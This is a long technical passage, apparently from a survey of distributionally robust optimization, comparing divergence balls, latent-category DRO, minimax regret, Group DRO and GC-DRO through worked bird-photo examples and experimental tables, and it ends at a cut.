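In classification, the steeper loss is usually also a calibrated surrogate. Hu and colleagues prove this for convex losses that depend on the margin, provided that examples with a margin of zero have positive weight. The Kullback-Leibler divergence always satisfies this condition, but the Pearson divergence may not, because it gives no weight to examples below its cutoff. Minimising a calibrated surrogate still targets the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training distribution, and the steeper loss gives outliers such as mislabelled photos more influence. The researchers conclude that the steeper loss does more harm than good in classification.

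Regression is different because people often train and test a regression model on the same loss, such as the squared error. A developer who wants to reduce the largest errors, even if the average error rises, can then do so with a steeper loss. Outliers are still a danger, so the researchers advise users to make sure the dataset has none.

### Limits of the theorems

A real model trained over a divergence ball may still differ from one trained by ERM. Theorem 2 assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted model. Hu and colleagues left open whether training on a finite sample approaches that ideal as the sample grows with the radius fixed. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, later proved convergence to the best worst-case loss under regularity conditions. Theorem 3 leads to ERM with a different loss, and two calibrated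 losses can produce different classifiers when the model is too limited to fit every example well. The steeper loss also depends on the data, the radius and the solution itself, so a developer couldn't write it down in advance.

In the four-group example, ERM and DRO can choose different classifiers. Suppose the shape classifier is always 90% confident in its answer, which matches its accuracy, while the background classifier is overconfident, at 99%. Their average cross-entropy losses are 0.33 and 0.24, so ERM chooses the background classifier. Over a Pearson ball of radius 0.5, the worst-case losses are 0.79 for shape and 0.95 for background, so DRO chooses the shape classifier.

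DRO chooses the more robust classifier here because the background classifier is overconfident. If the background classifier assigned 95% probability to its answers, in line with its accuracy, its worst-case loss would be 0.65 and DRO would choose it, even though its predictions and its dependence on the background would not change. A divergence ball with a surrogate loss can therefore favour the more robust classifier, but the definition of the set gives no reason to expect that it will.

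The two kinds of training also differ in experiments. Duchi and Namkoong found in a number of settings that training over a divergence ball improved performance on hard examples and moderately worsened average performance. A developer may want to reduce losses on hard examples, and the theorems give no reason to avoid using a divergence ball for that.

### Tying the weights together

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to two causes. First, developers train classifiers on a surrogate loss but care about the 0-1 loss. Second, an f-divergence ball doesn't link the weight of one example to the weight of another, so the adversary can add weight wherever the loss is high. Real shifts usually change the weights of related examples together. For example, if a developer starts to receive more photos of gulls in front of forests, photos of other seabirds in front of forests will probably become more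 common too.

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, warn against both unrepresentative sets and sets so large that they contain distributions on which no model can do well. Reducing the ball's radius limits every kind of distribution shift, including the one the developer cares about. Hu and colleagues instead excluded some kinds of shift from the set.

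They assumed a latent prior probability change, an idea that Storkey and Sugiyama had introduced in 2007. Each example belongs to one of S categories, z. Between training and test the proportions of the categories may change, but the data within each category stay the same:

$$q(x,y\mid z)=p(x,y\mid z),\qquad q(z)\ne p(z).$$

The uncertainty set contains every such q whose f-divergence from p is at most δ. The adversary now chooses one weight w(z) = q(z)/p(z) for each category, and the objective becomes

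$$\min_\theta\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{z} p(z)\,w(z)\,R_z(\theta),$$

where R_z is the risk within category z. The weights must be non-negative, average 1 and satisfy Σ p(z) f(w(z)) ≤ δ. The researchers call the inner maximum the structural adversarial risk. With a single category, the method reduces to ERM. If every training example is its own category, it reduces to the plain divergence ball.

For the Pearson divergence, the structural adversarial risk splits into two parts:

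$$R_{\text{s-adv}}(\theta)=R(\theta)+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\,\big(R_z(\theta)-R(\theta)\big)^2}.$$

The first part is the ordinary risk, and the second is the square root of the radius times the standard deviation of the risks across categories. This holds as long as the radius is small enough that no category's weight would fall below zero. If a classifier has the same risk in every category, the standard deviation is zero, so changing the proportions of the categories cannot increase its risk.

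Suppose the categories are the four groups of the example. The background classifier has an error rate of 0% in the two matched groups and 100% in the two mismatched groups. At a radius of 0.5, its structural adversarial risk is 20.4%, the same as before, because it classifies either all or none of the photos in each group correctly. The shape classifier has an error rate of 10% in every group, so its spread is zero and its structural adversarial risk is 10%. DRO now selects the shape classifier at any radius above about 0.053, where the adversary can raise the share of mismatched photos past 10%.

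This reversal depends on the categories. If the developer divides the photos only by label, the background classifier has a 5% error rate on both landbirds and waterbirds. Its spread is then zero, its structural adversarial risk is 5%, and DRO selects it at every radius. Users have to supply the categories from their knowledge of how the data might change. Hu and colleagues suggest using the class labels, finer sub-categories (such as types A, B and C of flu) or the times and places of data collection.

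The extra computation is small. At each training step, the algorithm finds the average loss in each category, computes the worst-case weights and follows the weighted gradient. The weights take the same form as those for single examples, with each category's average loss in place of an individual loss, so a formula or a short numerical search is enough to find them. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the adversary tends to put large weights on a few categories. The Pearson divergence penalises such large weights more heavily.

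Theorem 4 shows how quickly learning from a finite sample converges. If the model is linear in its parameters and the regularisation weakens at a suitable rate, the learned parameters and the structural adversarial risk both approach their ideal values at a rate of N^(−1/4) or better for N training examples. Under this bound, halving the error can take 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times at the usual rate of N^(−1/2). The proof covers a broad class of divergences, and the researchers note that a proof for one particular divergence might reach the usual rate.

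### Tests on eight datasets

Hu and colleagues compared ERM, DRO over a plain divergence ball, and DRO over categories on eight classification datasets, ranging in size from 748 blood-donation records to 70,000 handwritten digits. All models were linear and trained on cross-entropy. The radius was 0.5, and they averaged each result over 50 random train-test splits.

In one series of tests, the categories were the classes, so the assumed shift was a change in how common each class was. In a second series, on four of the datasets, the researchers merged the original classes into broader ones and used the originals as sub-categories. With handwritten digits, for example, the task became telling odd digits from even ones, and the ten digits were the sub-categories. The table shows selected error rates (%) for the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

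| Dataset and categories | Ordinary risk: ERM | Plain ball | Categories | Structural risk: ERM | Plain ball | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, classes | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Letter, classes | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| MNIST, classes | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |
| Satimage, classes | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
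| Satimage, sub-categories | 36.4 | 44.2 | 40.7 | 62.1 | 66.2 | 50.5 |
| Letter, sub-categories | 17.5 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |

The plain ball had a higher average error rate than ERM in all 12 comparisons. By Theorem 1, a higher error rate also means a higher adversarial risk under the 0-1 loss, so the plain ball did worse than ERM even on the measure it is supposed to improve. Its structural risk was lower than ERM's in only two of the 12 comparisons. Hu et al. suggest that the steeper loss had made the plain ball too sensitive to outliers.

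On Adult, a census dataset with two classes, the plain ball lowered the worst-case training loss from 1.28 to 0.69 but raised the ordinary training loss from 0.33 to 0.65. A model that gives both labels a probability of 50% has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, on every example, so no reweighting can raise it. The Adult model was close to this. It made about as many mistakes as the ERM model, but its much lower confidence made the surrogate loss robust to reweighting. The same happened on the blood-donation data, where all three measures of the training loss were 0.69.

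DRO over categories had the lowest structural risk in 11 of the 12 comparisons. On Adult, it lowered the structural risk from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error rate from 15.3% to 18.7%. The new model's structural risk and error rate are close, so it did about equally well on both classes. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely the class frequencies are to change.

The exception was Satimage, a set of satellite images, with its classes as categories. The ordinary error rate rose from 25.2% to 32.2%, and the structural risk was almost unchanged, at 39.6% compared with 39.5% for ERM. With the Pearson divergence, the method lowered the structural risk on Satimage from 33.7% to 32.0%, but it did not help on Letter with sub-categories, where ERM had 38.0% and the new method 38.9%.

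In both failures, DRO over categories lowered the structural risk measured by the training loss, from 1.41 to 1.38 on Satimage and from 0.74 to 0.66 on Letter, but it didn't reduce the number of mistakes. This fits Hu et al.'s diagnosis that grouping the examples limits the adversary's freedom, but developers still train on a different loss from the one they care about.

The tests were also favourable to the new method, because the researchers measured structural risk with the same categories, divergence and radius as in training, and produced the shift by reweighting held-out data. They describe the improvement as expected. The results show that linear models can learn to withstand a shift the developer has described correctly, at least when the shift is in the frequency of classes or sub-categories. None of the tests used a spurious attribute such as the background to form the categories,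 or measured what happens when the proportions change in ways the user did not foresee.

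## How large the set should be

Hu and colleagues used a radius of 0.5 in all their tests. In the four-group example, a cautious developer might want a radius large enough to cover a test distribution made up only of mismatched photos. These are 5% of the training data, so each would need a weight of 20 and every other photo a weight of 0. The Pearson divergence from the training distribution would then be 0.05 × 19² + 0.95 × 1² = 19.

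The table shows the adversarial risk of both classifiers at four radii. In the plain ball, the adversary can reweight individual photos. In the last two columns, it can only change the proportions of the four groups.

| Radius | Largest share of mismatched photos | Plain ball: background | Plain ball: shape | Four groups: background | Four groups: shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 14.2% | 8.1% | 10% |
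| 0.5 | 20.4% | 20.4% | 31.2% | 20.4% | 10% |
| 4.26 | 50% | 50% | 72% | 50% | 10% |
| 19 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

At radius 19, the plain ball contains the distribution the developer is worried about. But at that radius every classifier with a training error of at least 5% has an adversarial risk of 100%, so adversarial risk can't rank these two classifiers. At smaller radii, the background classifier has the lower adversarial risk, as Theorem 1 implies.

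With the adversary limited to the four groups, radius 19 still separates the classifiers, at 100% against 10%. But even with the right groups, DRO picks the background classifier when the radius is below about 0.053. The shape and size of the set are therefore separate choices, because the shape determines which kinds of shift the set contains and the radius determines how large those shifts can be.

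Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, express the trade-off over size as a bound. They study Wasserstein balls, which contain every distribution reachable from the training distribution by moving probability mass at a limited cost. Their bound on a model's excess loss in use has three parts:

- A term proportional to the distance between the test distribution and the nearest member of the set, which falls as the radius grows.
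- A penalty for robustness, which rises with the radius.
- A remainder that doesn't depend on the radius.

Earlier bounds only increased with the radius of the uncertainty set, so they couldn't show any benefit from a larger set. The new bound can show a benefit, but the best radius depends on where the test distribution lies.

### Sampling error and real shifts

Most of the precise statistical rules for choosing a radius deal with sampling error, not with shifts. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) point out in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* that sampling error shrinks roughly as 1/√N for N examples, while the effect of a shift or of corrupted data usually remains however large the sample is.

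Under the usual rule, the developer picks a confidence level, say 95%, and makes the set just large enough to contain the true distribution with that probability. For a Wasserstein ball, Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a radius that shrinks as

$$N^{-1/\max(d,\,2p)},$$

where d is the number of dimensions of the data and p is the power to which the transport cost raises distances. In 20 dimensions, with p equal to 1 or 2, halving the radius takes about a million times as much data. A ball this large also contains many irrelevant distributions. If the developer knows that some components of the data are independent of each other, a set built around that fact can be smaller at the same confidence level.

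Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, change the shape of the set in another way. They first find a provisional decision, then restrict the distribution only in the direction that raises the expected cost of that decision fastest. This shape too gave less conservative solutions with the same guarantee, but the set is still meant to cover the distribution that produced the sample.

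The four-group example shows why such rules don't settle how large a set for real shifts should be. Suppose a developer has 10,000 photos, 5% of them mismatched, and wants an upper limit on the share of mismatched photos in the training distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the bounds that Schuurmans and Patrinos discuss, adds a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{2N}},$$

where β is the accepted probability of error. At 95% confidence the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so the limit is 6.2%. With a million photos it is 5.1%. Both are below 10%, so DRO over either range selects the background classifier. If half the photos in use are mismatched, both ranges exclude the test distribution, and the larger sample only makes the set narrower.

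According to Li and colleagues, most existing guarantees for DRO require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows, which makes DRO a tool against overfitting rather than a sizeable shift. A radius meant for a real shift has to stay fixed as the sample grows.

Chan and colleagues study a set with two separate parameters, a Kullback-Leibler radius for sampling error and a total variation limit on the fraction of probability that corruption or a shift may have moved. The radius follows from the sample size and the confidence level, but the total variation limit has to come from knowledge about how the data might change. Li and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that without any such knowledge, reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible.

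### Rare examples and wrong labels

A set wide enough to cover a rare group also lets the adversary put more weight on mislabeled examples. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the photos in the four-group example. A set of subpopulations must allow weights of up to 40 to include a distribution of only these photos. If 1% of all photos are mislabeled, the same weights can raise their share to 40%. If 2.5% are mislabeled, they can make up the entire worst-case distribution.

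The adversary can't distinguish the two kinds of photo because it uses only the loss. A classifier that relies on the background has a high loss on a waterbird on land, and an accurate classifier has a high loss on a mislabelled gull. Classical robust statistics handles high losses the opposite way, by removing or down-weighting examples that look like outliers. Chan and colleagues trace this conflict to the lack of assumptions about the true distribution. If that distribution could be anything, no procedure can distinguish an outlier from a genuine but unusual example. Even the smallest set with their guarantee allows a fraction of the probability to move onto any single point, so the worst case can be infinite when the loss has no upper limit. Assuming that the distribution belongs to a known family, such as the normal distributions, rules out many of these cases.

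DORO (Zhai et al., 2021), an early attempt to combine the two approaches, discards the highest losses before finding the worst case. The developer sets ε, the fraction discarded, to allow for outliers, and sets α to protect small groups.

The researchers tested DORO on CelebA with 16 overlapping groups. ERM had an average accuracy of 95.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 53.9%. Training on CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction α of examples, lowered average accuracy to 82.8% but raised worst-group accuracy to 66.4%. Adding DORO raised both, to 92.9% and 72.2%. It also made training steadier, reducing the standard deviation of average accuracy across passes through the data from 11.5 to 4.0 percentage points, though for ERM it was only 0.7. On CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments, worst-group accuracy was 64.6% for ERM, 63.9% for CVaR and 68.0% for CVaR with DORO. With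 a Pearson ball on CelebA, DORO raised worst-group accuracy only from 67.8% to 68.3%, well within the margin of error.

The smallest CelebA group contains about 0.8% of the data, so a set that includes the distribution made up only of that group requires α = 0.008, which allows weights of up to 125. But DORO had its highest worst-group accuracy at α = 0.25, which limits the weights to 4, so the set that worked best was far too small to contain that distribution. DORO can train without group labels, but Zhai and colleagues used validation data with group labels to choose the settings, including α, and the final models. They found model selection without such labels very hard.

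DORO's theoretical guarantee is also weak for small groups. If σ² is an upper limit on the mean squared loss, the worst group's average loss is at most the larger of three times the DORO risk and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}.$$

But a group that makes up a fraction α of the data cannot have an average loss above σ/√α. The guarantee therefore improves on this bound only when ε is below roughly α/9. For the smallest CelebA group, outliers would have to make up less than 0.09% of the data. Zhai and colleagues guess that the real figure is about 0.5%.

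Limiting the adversary to named groups doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose 10% of the labels in the four-group example flip at random, and the developer forms the groups from the recorded labels. The recorded group "waterbird on land" then contains 225 waterbirds and 475 mislabelled landbirds. The shape classifier still recognises 90% of birds correctly, but it disagrees with 64% of the labels in this group. A coin toss would disagree with only 50%, so minimising worst-group error would favour the coin toss over the shape classifier.

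In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) flipped 30% of the Waterbirds training labels. The worst-group accuracy of Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst of several named groups, fell from 90.6% to 52.2%.

Their own method, POTER, chooses weights by comparing the training data with a reference distribution instead of using the loss. It builds this distribution from a small validation set with correct labels and known groups, giving most of the weight to the minority groups. Within each class, it then computes the optimal transport distance, which measures how far the training data must move in image-feature space to match the reference data. Training photos that increase this distance get low weights, and POTER then trains the model as usual on the weighted data. A photo of a landbird on land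 mislabeled "waterbird" gets a low weight because it doesn't look like the waterbirds on land in the reference data.

With 30% of labels flipped, POTER had a worst-group accuracy of 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA. Group DRO had 54.8% on CelebA. In a harsher test on Waterbirds, the researchers flipped 60% of the labels in the two minority groups and none elsewhere. POTER reached 78.3%, while KNN-RAD, a method that corrects labels by looking at similar examples, fell to 7.5%.

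POTER distinguishes rare photos from mislabelled ones by using correctly labelled examples of the rare groups. The developer uses those examples to specify the distribution to train for, so POTER has no adversary and no radius. Jo and colleagues leave open what to do when a group is missing from the validation set.

### Minimax regret

Some test distributions are hard for every model, for instance because their labels are noisy. A wide set is likely to include such distributions, and they can determine the worst case even though no choice of model would help much. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose to subtract the part of the loss that no available model can avoid. The regret of a model θ on a distribution q is its risk there minus the lowest risk any available model has there, and training solves

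$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{q\in Q}\ \Big[R_q(\theta)-\inf_{\theta'}R_q(\theta')\Big].$$

In their example, the task is to estimate a mean under squared error, and the only available estimates are 0.3 and 0.6. The value is always 0.1 under the first distribution, and 0 or 1 with equal probability under the second.

| Estimate | Risk, first distribution | Risk, second distribution | Regret, first | Regret, second |
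|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

DRO selects the estimate 0.6 because its highest risk is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for the estimate 0.3. But 0.25 of the risk under the second distribution is noise that no estimate can avoid. Minimax regret selects 0.3, which has 0.03 more risk than 0.6 under the second distribution but 0.21 less under the first.

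Agarwal and Zhang also describe a case where DRO arguably chooses better. Model A has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, model B has risks of slightly more than 0.5 and 0.4, and model C has risks of 0 and 1. Because C has a risk of 0 on the first distribution, regret there is measured against 0. A's worst regret is then 0.5 and B's is slightly more, so minimax regret picks A. DRO picks B, which has a slightly higher risk than A on the first distribution but a risk 0.5 lower on the second.

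In the four-group example, the developer should give up the background classifier at a much larger radius under minimax regret than under DRO. Suppose only the background and shape classifiers are available and the adversary may only change the group proportions. If no photos are mismatched, the shape classifier's regret is 10 percentage points. The background classifier's regret exceeds this only when more than 20% of photos can be mismatched, which requires a radius of about 0.47. DRO switches at 0.053 because it ignores how much worse the shape classifier does when the shift doesn't occur.

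Minimizing worst-case regret instead of worst-case error still doesn't make the plain divergence ball favour the shape classifier. At radius 19, where both classifiers have a worst-case error of 100%, the worst-case regret is about 95% for background and 100% for shape. Mistakes that both classifiers make cancel in the regret. The background classifier makes 450 mistakes that the shape classifier doesn't, and the shape classifier makes 950 that the background classifier doesn't, so the adversary can raise the shape classifier's regret further. The same holds for any two classifiers under the 0-1 loss, since the one with more training errors also makes more errors that the other doesn't. Minimax regret between two classifiers over a divergence ball therefore never favours the one with the higher training error.

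The method still requires choosing the set in advance. Agarwal and Zhang assume that every test distribution is a reweighting of the training distribution, with weights of at most B. The error from having only n training examples then scales as B/√n, so raising B from 4 to 40 requires 100 times as much data to keep that error the same. With squared error and a convex class of models, the rate improves to B/n. Low regret on every distribution in the set also requires a single model that does nearly as well on each distribution as the best model for that distribution.

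Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, illustrate the pessimism of DRO over Wasserstein balls with a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.10 and sells them at 2, with demand averaging 100. The newsvendor orders about 117 papers under ERM and about 112 under DRO. The larger order earns more under most of the normal demand distributions in the ball, and where it earns less, the difference is much smaller. But they also prove that for strictly convex quadratic losses, the ERM solution minimises worst-case regret at every radius, so switching from risk to regret returns the developer to the training solution. For some simple piecewise-linear losses, even computing the worst-case regret of one decision is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

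Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, found a clearer advantage for minimax regret in linear regression with many outputs, a problem to which that ERM result doesn't apply. DRO's worst-case regret can exceed the best achievable by a factor that grows with the numbers of inputs and outputs, and ERM's can be arbitrarily large. Minimax regret attains the best possible rate, but so does ERM with a simple penalty on large coefficients, and so does DRO when there are only a few outputs. All of these results take the radius as given.

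### Setting the radius

Hu and colleagues suggest how to choose the radius of the set based on categories. In their formula for the Pearson divergence, √δ multiplies the spread of risks across categories, which they call the sensitivity. A developer can estimate the sensitivity and the average risk by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. They then raise the radius as long as the fall in sensitivity seems worth the rise in average risk.

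Suppose the developer in the four-group example also has a third classifier, which mostly uses the bird's shape but sometimes errs because of the background. It misclassifies 6% of matched photos and 20% of mismatched ones.

| Classifier | Average error | Sensitivity (percentage points) | Radii at which DRO selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 5% | 21.8 | Below 0.008 |
| Mixed | 6.7% | 3.1 | 0.008 to 1.17 |
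| Shape | 10% | 0 | Above 1.17 |

Moving from the background classifier to the mixed one looks worthwhile, because it greatly reduces sensitivity and adds 1.7 points of average error. Moving on to the shape classifier adds another 3.3 points and removes the little sensitivity that remains. Stopping at the mixed classifier, as many developers would, is right only if fewer than about 29% of the photos in use are mismatched.

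Cross-validation on the training data can measure how much performance each radius sacrifices, but it can't show whether the future figure will be above or below 29%. Validation data that resemble the test conditions could help, if the developer has them. The estimated sensitivity also depends on how the photos are categorized. If the developer divides them only by label, the procedure gives no reason to raise the radius.

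Developers can also choose an acceptable loss instead of a radius. Robust satisficing takes this target and selects the model whose loss above it grows most slowly with distance from the training distribution. Li and colleagues compared it with DRO when the developer has partial information about the shift. Their analysis favours DRO when the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, but satisficing can do better when the developer knows the direction and badly underestimates the size. Fiechtner and Blanchet also mention a recent method, Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization, that compares a decision's worst-case loss with the best achievable worst-case loss at every radius at once. With either method, the developer doesn't have to commit to one radius but still has to choose how to measure the distance between distributions.

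## Sets built from named groups

A developer who can name the groups in advance doesn't have to choose a radius. In Group DRO, the method from Sagawa and colleagues, the uncertainty set contains every mixture of m named groups, in any proportions:

$$Q=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g\ :\ q_g\ge 0,\ \ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g=1\Big\},$$

where P_g is the distribution of examples within group g. The developer has to know which group each training example belongs to, but the trained model doesn't need this information for new examples. The set also assumes that the data within each group stay the same, so it leaves out shifts inside a group.

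### The worst mixture is a single group

A model's expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of its risks in the groups. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the adversary puts all the probability on the group with the highest risk. The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ R_g(\theta).$$

In the four-group example, the worst-group error is 100% for the background classifier and 10% for the shape classifier, so Group DRO selects the shape classifier.

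Sagawa and colleagues credit Hu and colleagues with an earlier version of this setting, in which the groups were the classes. The set that Hu and colleagues built from latent categories becomes the Group DRO set once its radius is large enough. With the Pearson divergence, the radius must be at least 1/p − 1, where p is the smallest group's share of the data. This threshold is 39 in the four-group example and about 85 in Waterbirds. A plain divergence ball of that size would be useless, but the large radius is workable here because the adversary can change only the four group weights.

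A drawback of dropping the radius is that Group DRO does not use knowledge of how common each group will be. The mixed classifier from the previous section misclassifies 6% of matched photos and 20% of mismatched ones. If a tenth of the photos in use are mismatched, its overall error is 7.4%, compared with 10% for the shape classifier. Group DRO still selects the shape classifier because that classifier has the lower worst-group error.

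### Training step by step

The training algorithm keeps one weight per group and updates the weights and the model together. Each step has four parts:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the model's loss on the example and η_q is a step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
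4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example's loss, multiplied by the group's new weight.

Suppose four groups each have a weight of 0.25, η_q is 0.1, and the algorithm draws a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. The group's weight grows by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22, and is 0.289 after rescaling. The other three weights fall to 0.237. If the loss had been 0.1, the group's weight would have risen only to 0.252. These small changes compound, so a group whose loss stays above the others' gradually dominates training. If the weights stayed equal, the algorithm would train on a balanced sample of the groups.

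An older algorithm by Oren and colleagues picked the groups with the highest losses at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings and proved that their own method, which uses gradual updates, converges. If the loss is convex, the gap between the worst-group loss their method reaches and the lowest possible one shrinks as 1/√T after T steps. The bound on this gap is also roughly proportional to the number of groups, so doubling that number can require about four times as many steps. In practice, an epoch (one pass through the data) took less than 5% longer than with ordinary training.

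### Groups that hide the problem

Group DRO protects only against changes in the proportions of the named groups. If the developer in the four-group example divides the photos by bird type alone, the background classifier's error is 5% in both groups. Dividing by background alone gives the same result, because 250 of the 5,000 photos on land show waterbirds and 250 of the 5,000 photos on water show landbirds. The shape classifier's error is 10% in every group, so Group DRO selects the background classifier under either division.

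In both sets, each group contains 5% mismatched photos, so every mixture of the groups does too, and no choice of weights produces the shift the developer fears. Only groups defined by both bird type and background separate the matched photos from the mismatched ones and reveal a classifier that relies on the background.

Groups that contain some information about both attributes can fail in the same way. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, give an example with two equally large groups, which bird photos can illustrate:

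| | Photos on land | Photos on water |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Half landbirds, half waterbirds | All waterbirds |
| Group 2 | All landbirds | Half landbirds, half waterbirds |

To weaken the link between water and waterbirds, the adversary has to make photos of landbirds on water more common. Those photos are all in group 2, where every photo on land shows a landbird, so giving group 2 more weight also strengthens the link between land and landbirds. If each background makes up half of each group, the bird and background are mismatched in a quarter of the photos in each group, and therefore in a quarter of any mixture of the groups. The background would stop predicting the label only if half the photos were mismatched.

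Zhou and colleagues propose to let the adversary also reweight examples within each group. Their method, group-conditional DRO (GC-DRO), limits the two kinds of weight separately:

$$q(g)\le\frac{p(g)}{\alpha},\qquad \frac{1}{N}\le q(x,y\mid g)\le\frac{1}{\beta\,n_g},$$

where n_g is the number of examples in group g and N is the total. Within a group, the examples with the highest losses get 1/β times their usual weight, and the rest get a reduced weight. The lower limit of 1/N makes this selection stricter in large groups. With β = 0.2, for instance, the adversary raises the weights of about 18% of the examples in a group that makes up a tenth of the data, but only about 11% in a group that makes up half. The algorithm updates the group weights at every step but recomputes the weights within groups only about once per epoch, because sorting all the losses is slow and frequent changes can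 destabilise training.

The researchers tested GC-DRO on groups drawn badly on purpose. In CelebA, they put all the blond men in one group with 48,749 dark-haired women and no blond women, so upweighting that group to help blond men would also strengthen the link between women and dark hair. They did something similar in MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction in that dataset. A third task was to classify tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or normal, with the writer's dialect as the spurious attribute.

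The table gives worst-group accuracy (%), always over groups defined by each combination of label and spurious attribute. For Group DRO, it gives the result for the better of two versions.

| Dataset | Groups used in training | ERM | Group DRO | GC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Two conflicting groups | 40.1 | 46.0 | 82.9 |
| MultiNLI | Three conflicting groups | 70.8 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Tweets | Dialect only | 34.3 | 36.2 | 48.4 |
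| Tweets | Eight clusters of similar tweets | 34.3 | 34.5 | 45.1 |
| Tweets | Dialect crossed with label | 34.3 | 56.8 | 57.3 |

With poorly defined groups, Group DRO did little better than ERM. GC-DRO recovered much of the lost performance, but its average accuracy was lower, at 89.3% on CelebA compared with 95.8% for Group DRO. On the tweets, even GC-DRO performed well below plain Group DRO with the right groups.

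The gains are hard to attribute to the uncertainty set alone. Under the 0-1 loss, an adversary that reweights examples within a group just adds weight to the mistakes, as in a divergence ball. If the developer divides the four-group example by bird type and sets β = 0.2, the worst-case error is 25% for the background classifier and 50% for the shape classifier, so the background classifier still has the lower worst-case error. GC-DRO's gains must therefore come from the surrogate loss and the way the networks learn. Zhou and colleagues also chose the settings and the final models by worst-group accuracy on validation data with the correct groups, which a developer who has only badly drawn groups couldn't do.

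Unnecessary divisions harm group DRO much less than missing ones. Splitting the correct groups further keeps every mixture of the original groups in the uncertainty set, although the smaller groups are harder to learn from. Sagawa and colleagues tested an imprecise division of CelebA by replacing gender with whether the person wears lipstick. They then added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, giving 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used gender and 37.8% for ERM.

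### Networks that fit every training example

Even with the right groups, Group DRO may have little effect on a large neural network, which can often fit every training example almost perfectly. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the model is nearly optimal for both ERM and Group DRO. Further training also changes little, because a loss near zero multiplies a group's weight by a factor near 1 and the gradients vanish.

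At this point, the groups differ in how well the model does on new examples. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalizing large parameters 1,000 to 10,000 times more strongly than usual or by stopping training early, after one epoch for the image datasets and three for MultiNLI. The table shows accuracy (%) on test data.

| Dataset | Training | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: Group DRO | Average: ERM | Average: Group DRO |
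|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| Waterbirds | Stopped early | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | Stopped early | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
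| MultiNLI | Stopped early | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

On CelebA, Group DRO matched ERM's worst-group accuracy under standard training but more than doubled it with a strong penalty. The penalty alone can't explain the gain, because it lowered ERM's accuracy on the worst group. When a network can't fit all its training data, ERM fits the rare groups poorly. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, while Group DRO classified 97.5% correctly. The benefit of a stronger penalty depends on the model, and it didn't help the language model used for MultiNLI.

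Even a regularised network generalises less well on small groups. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points between training and test data in the smallest group but by only 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. The added term is larger for smaller groups, so they get more weight in training than their loss alone would give them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, while average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. When C was too large, the smaller groups did better at the expense of the larger ones.

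### Why the weights stop mattering

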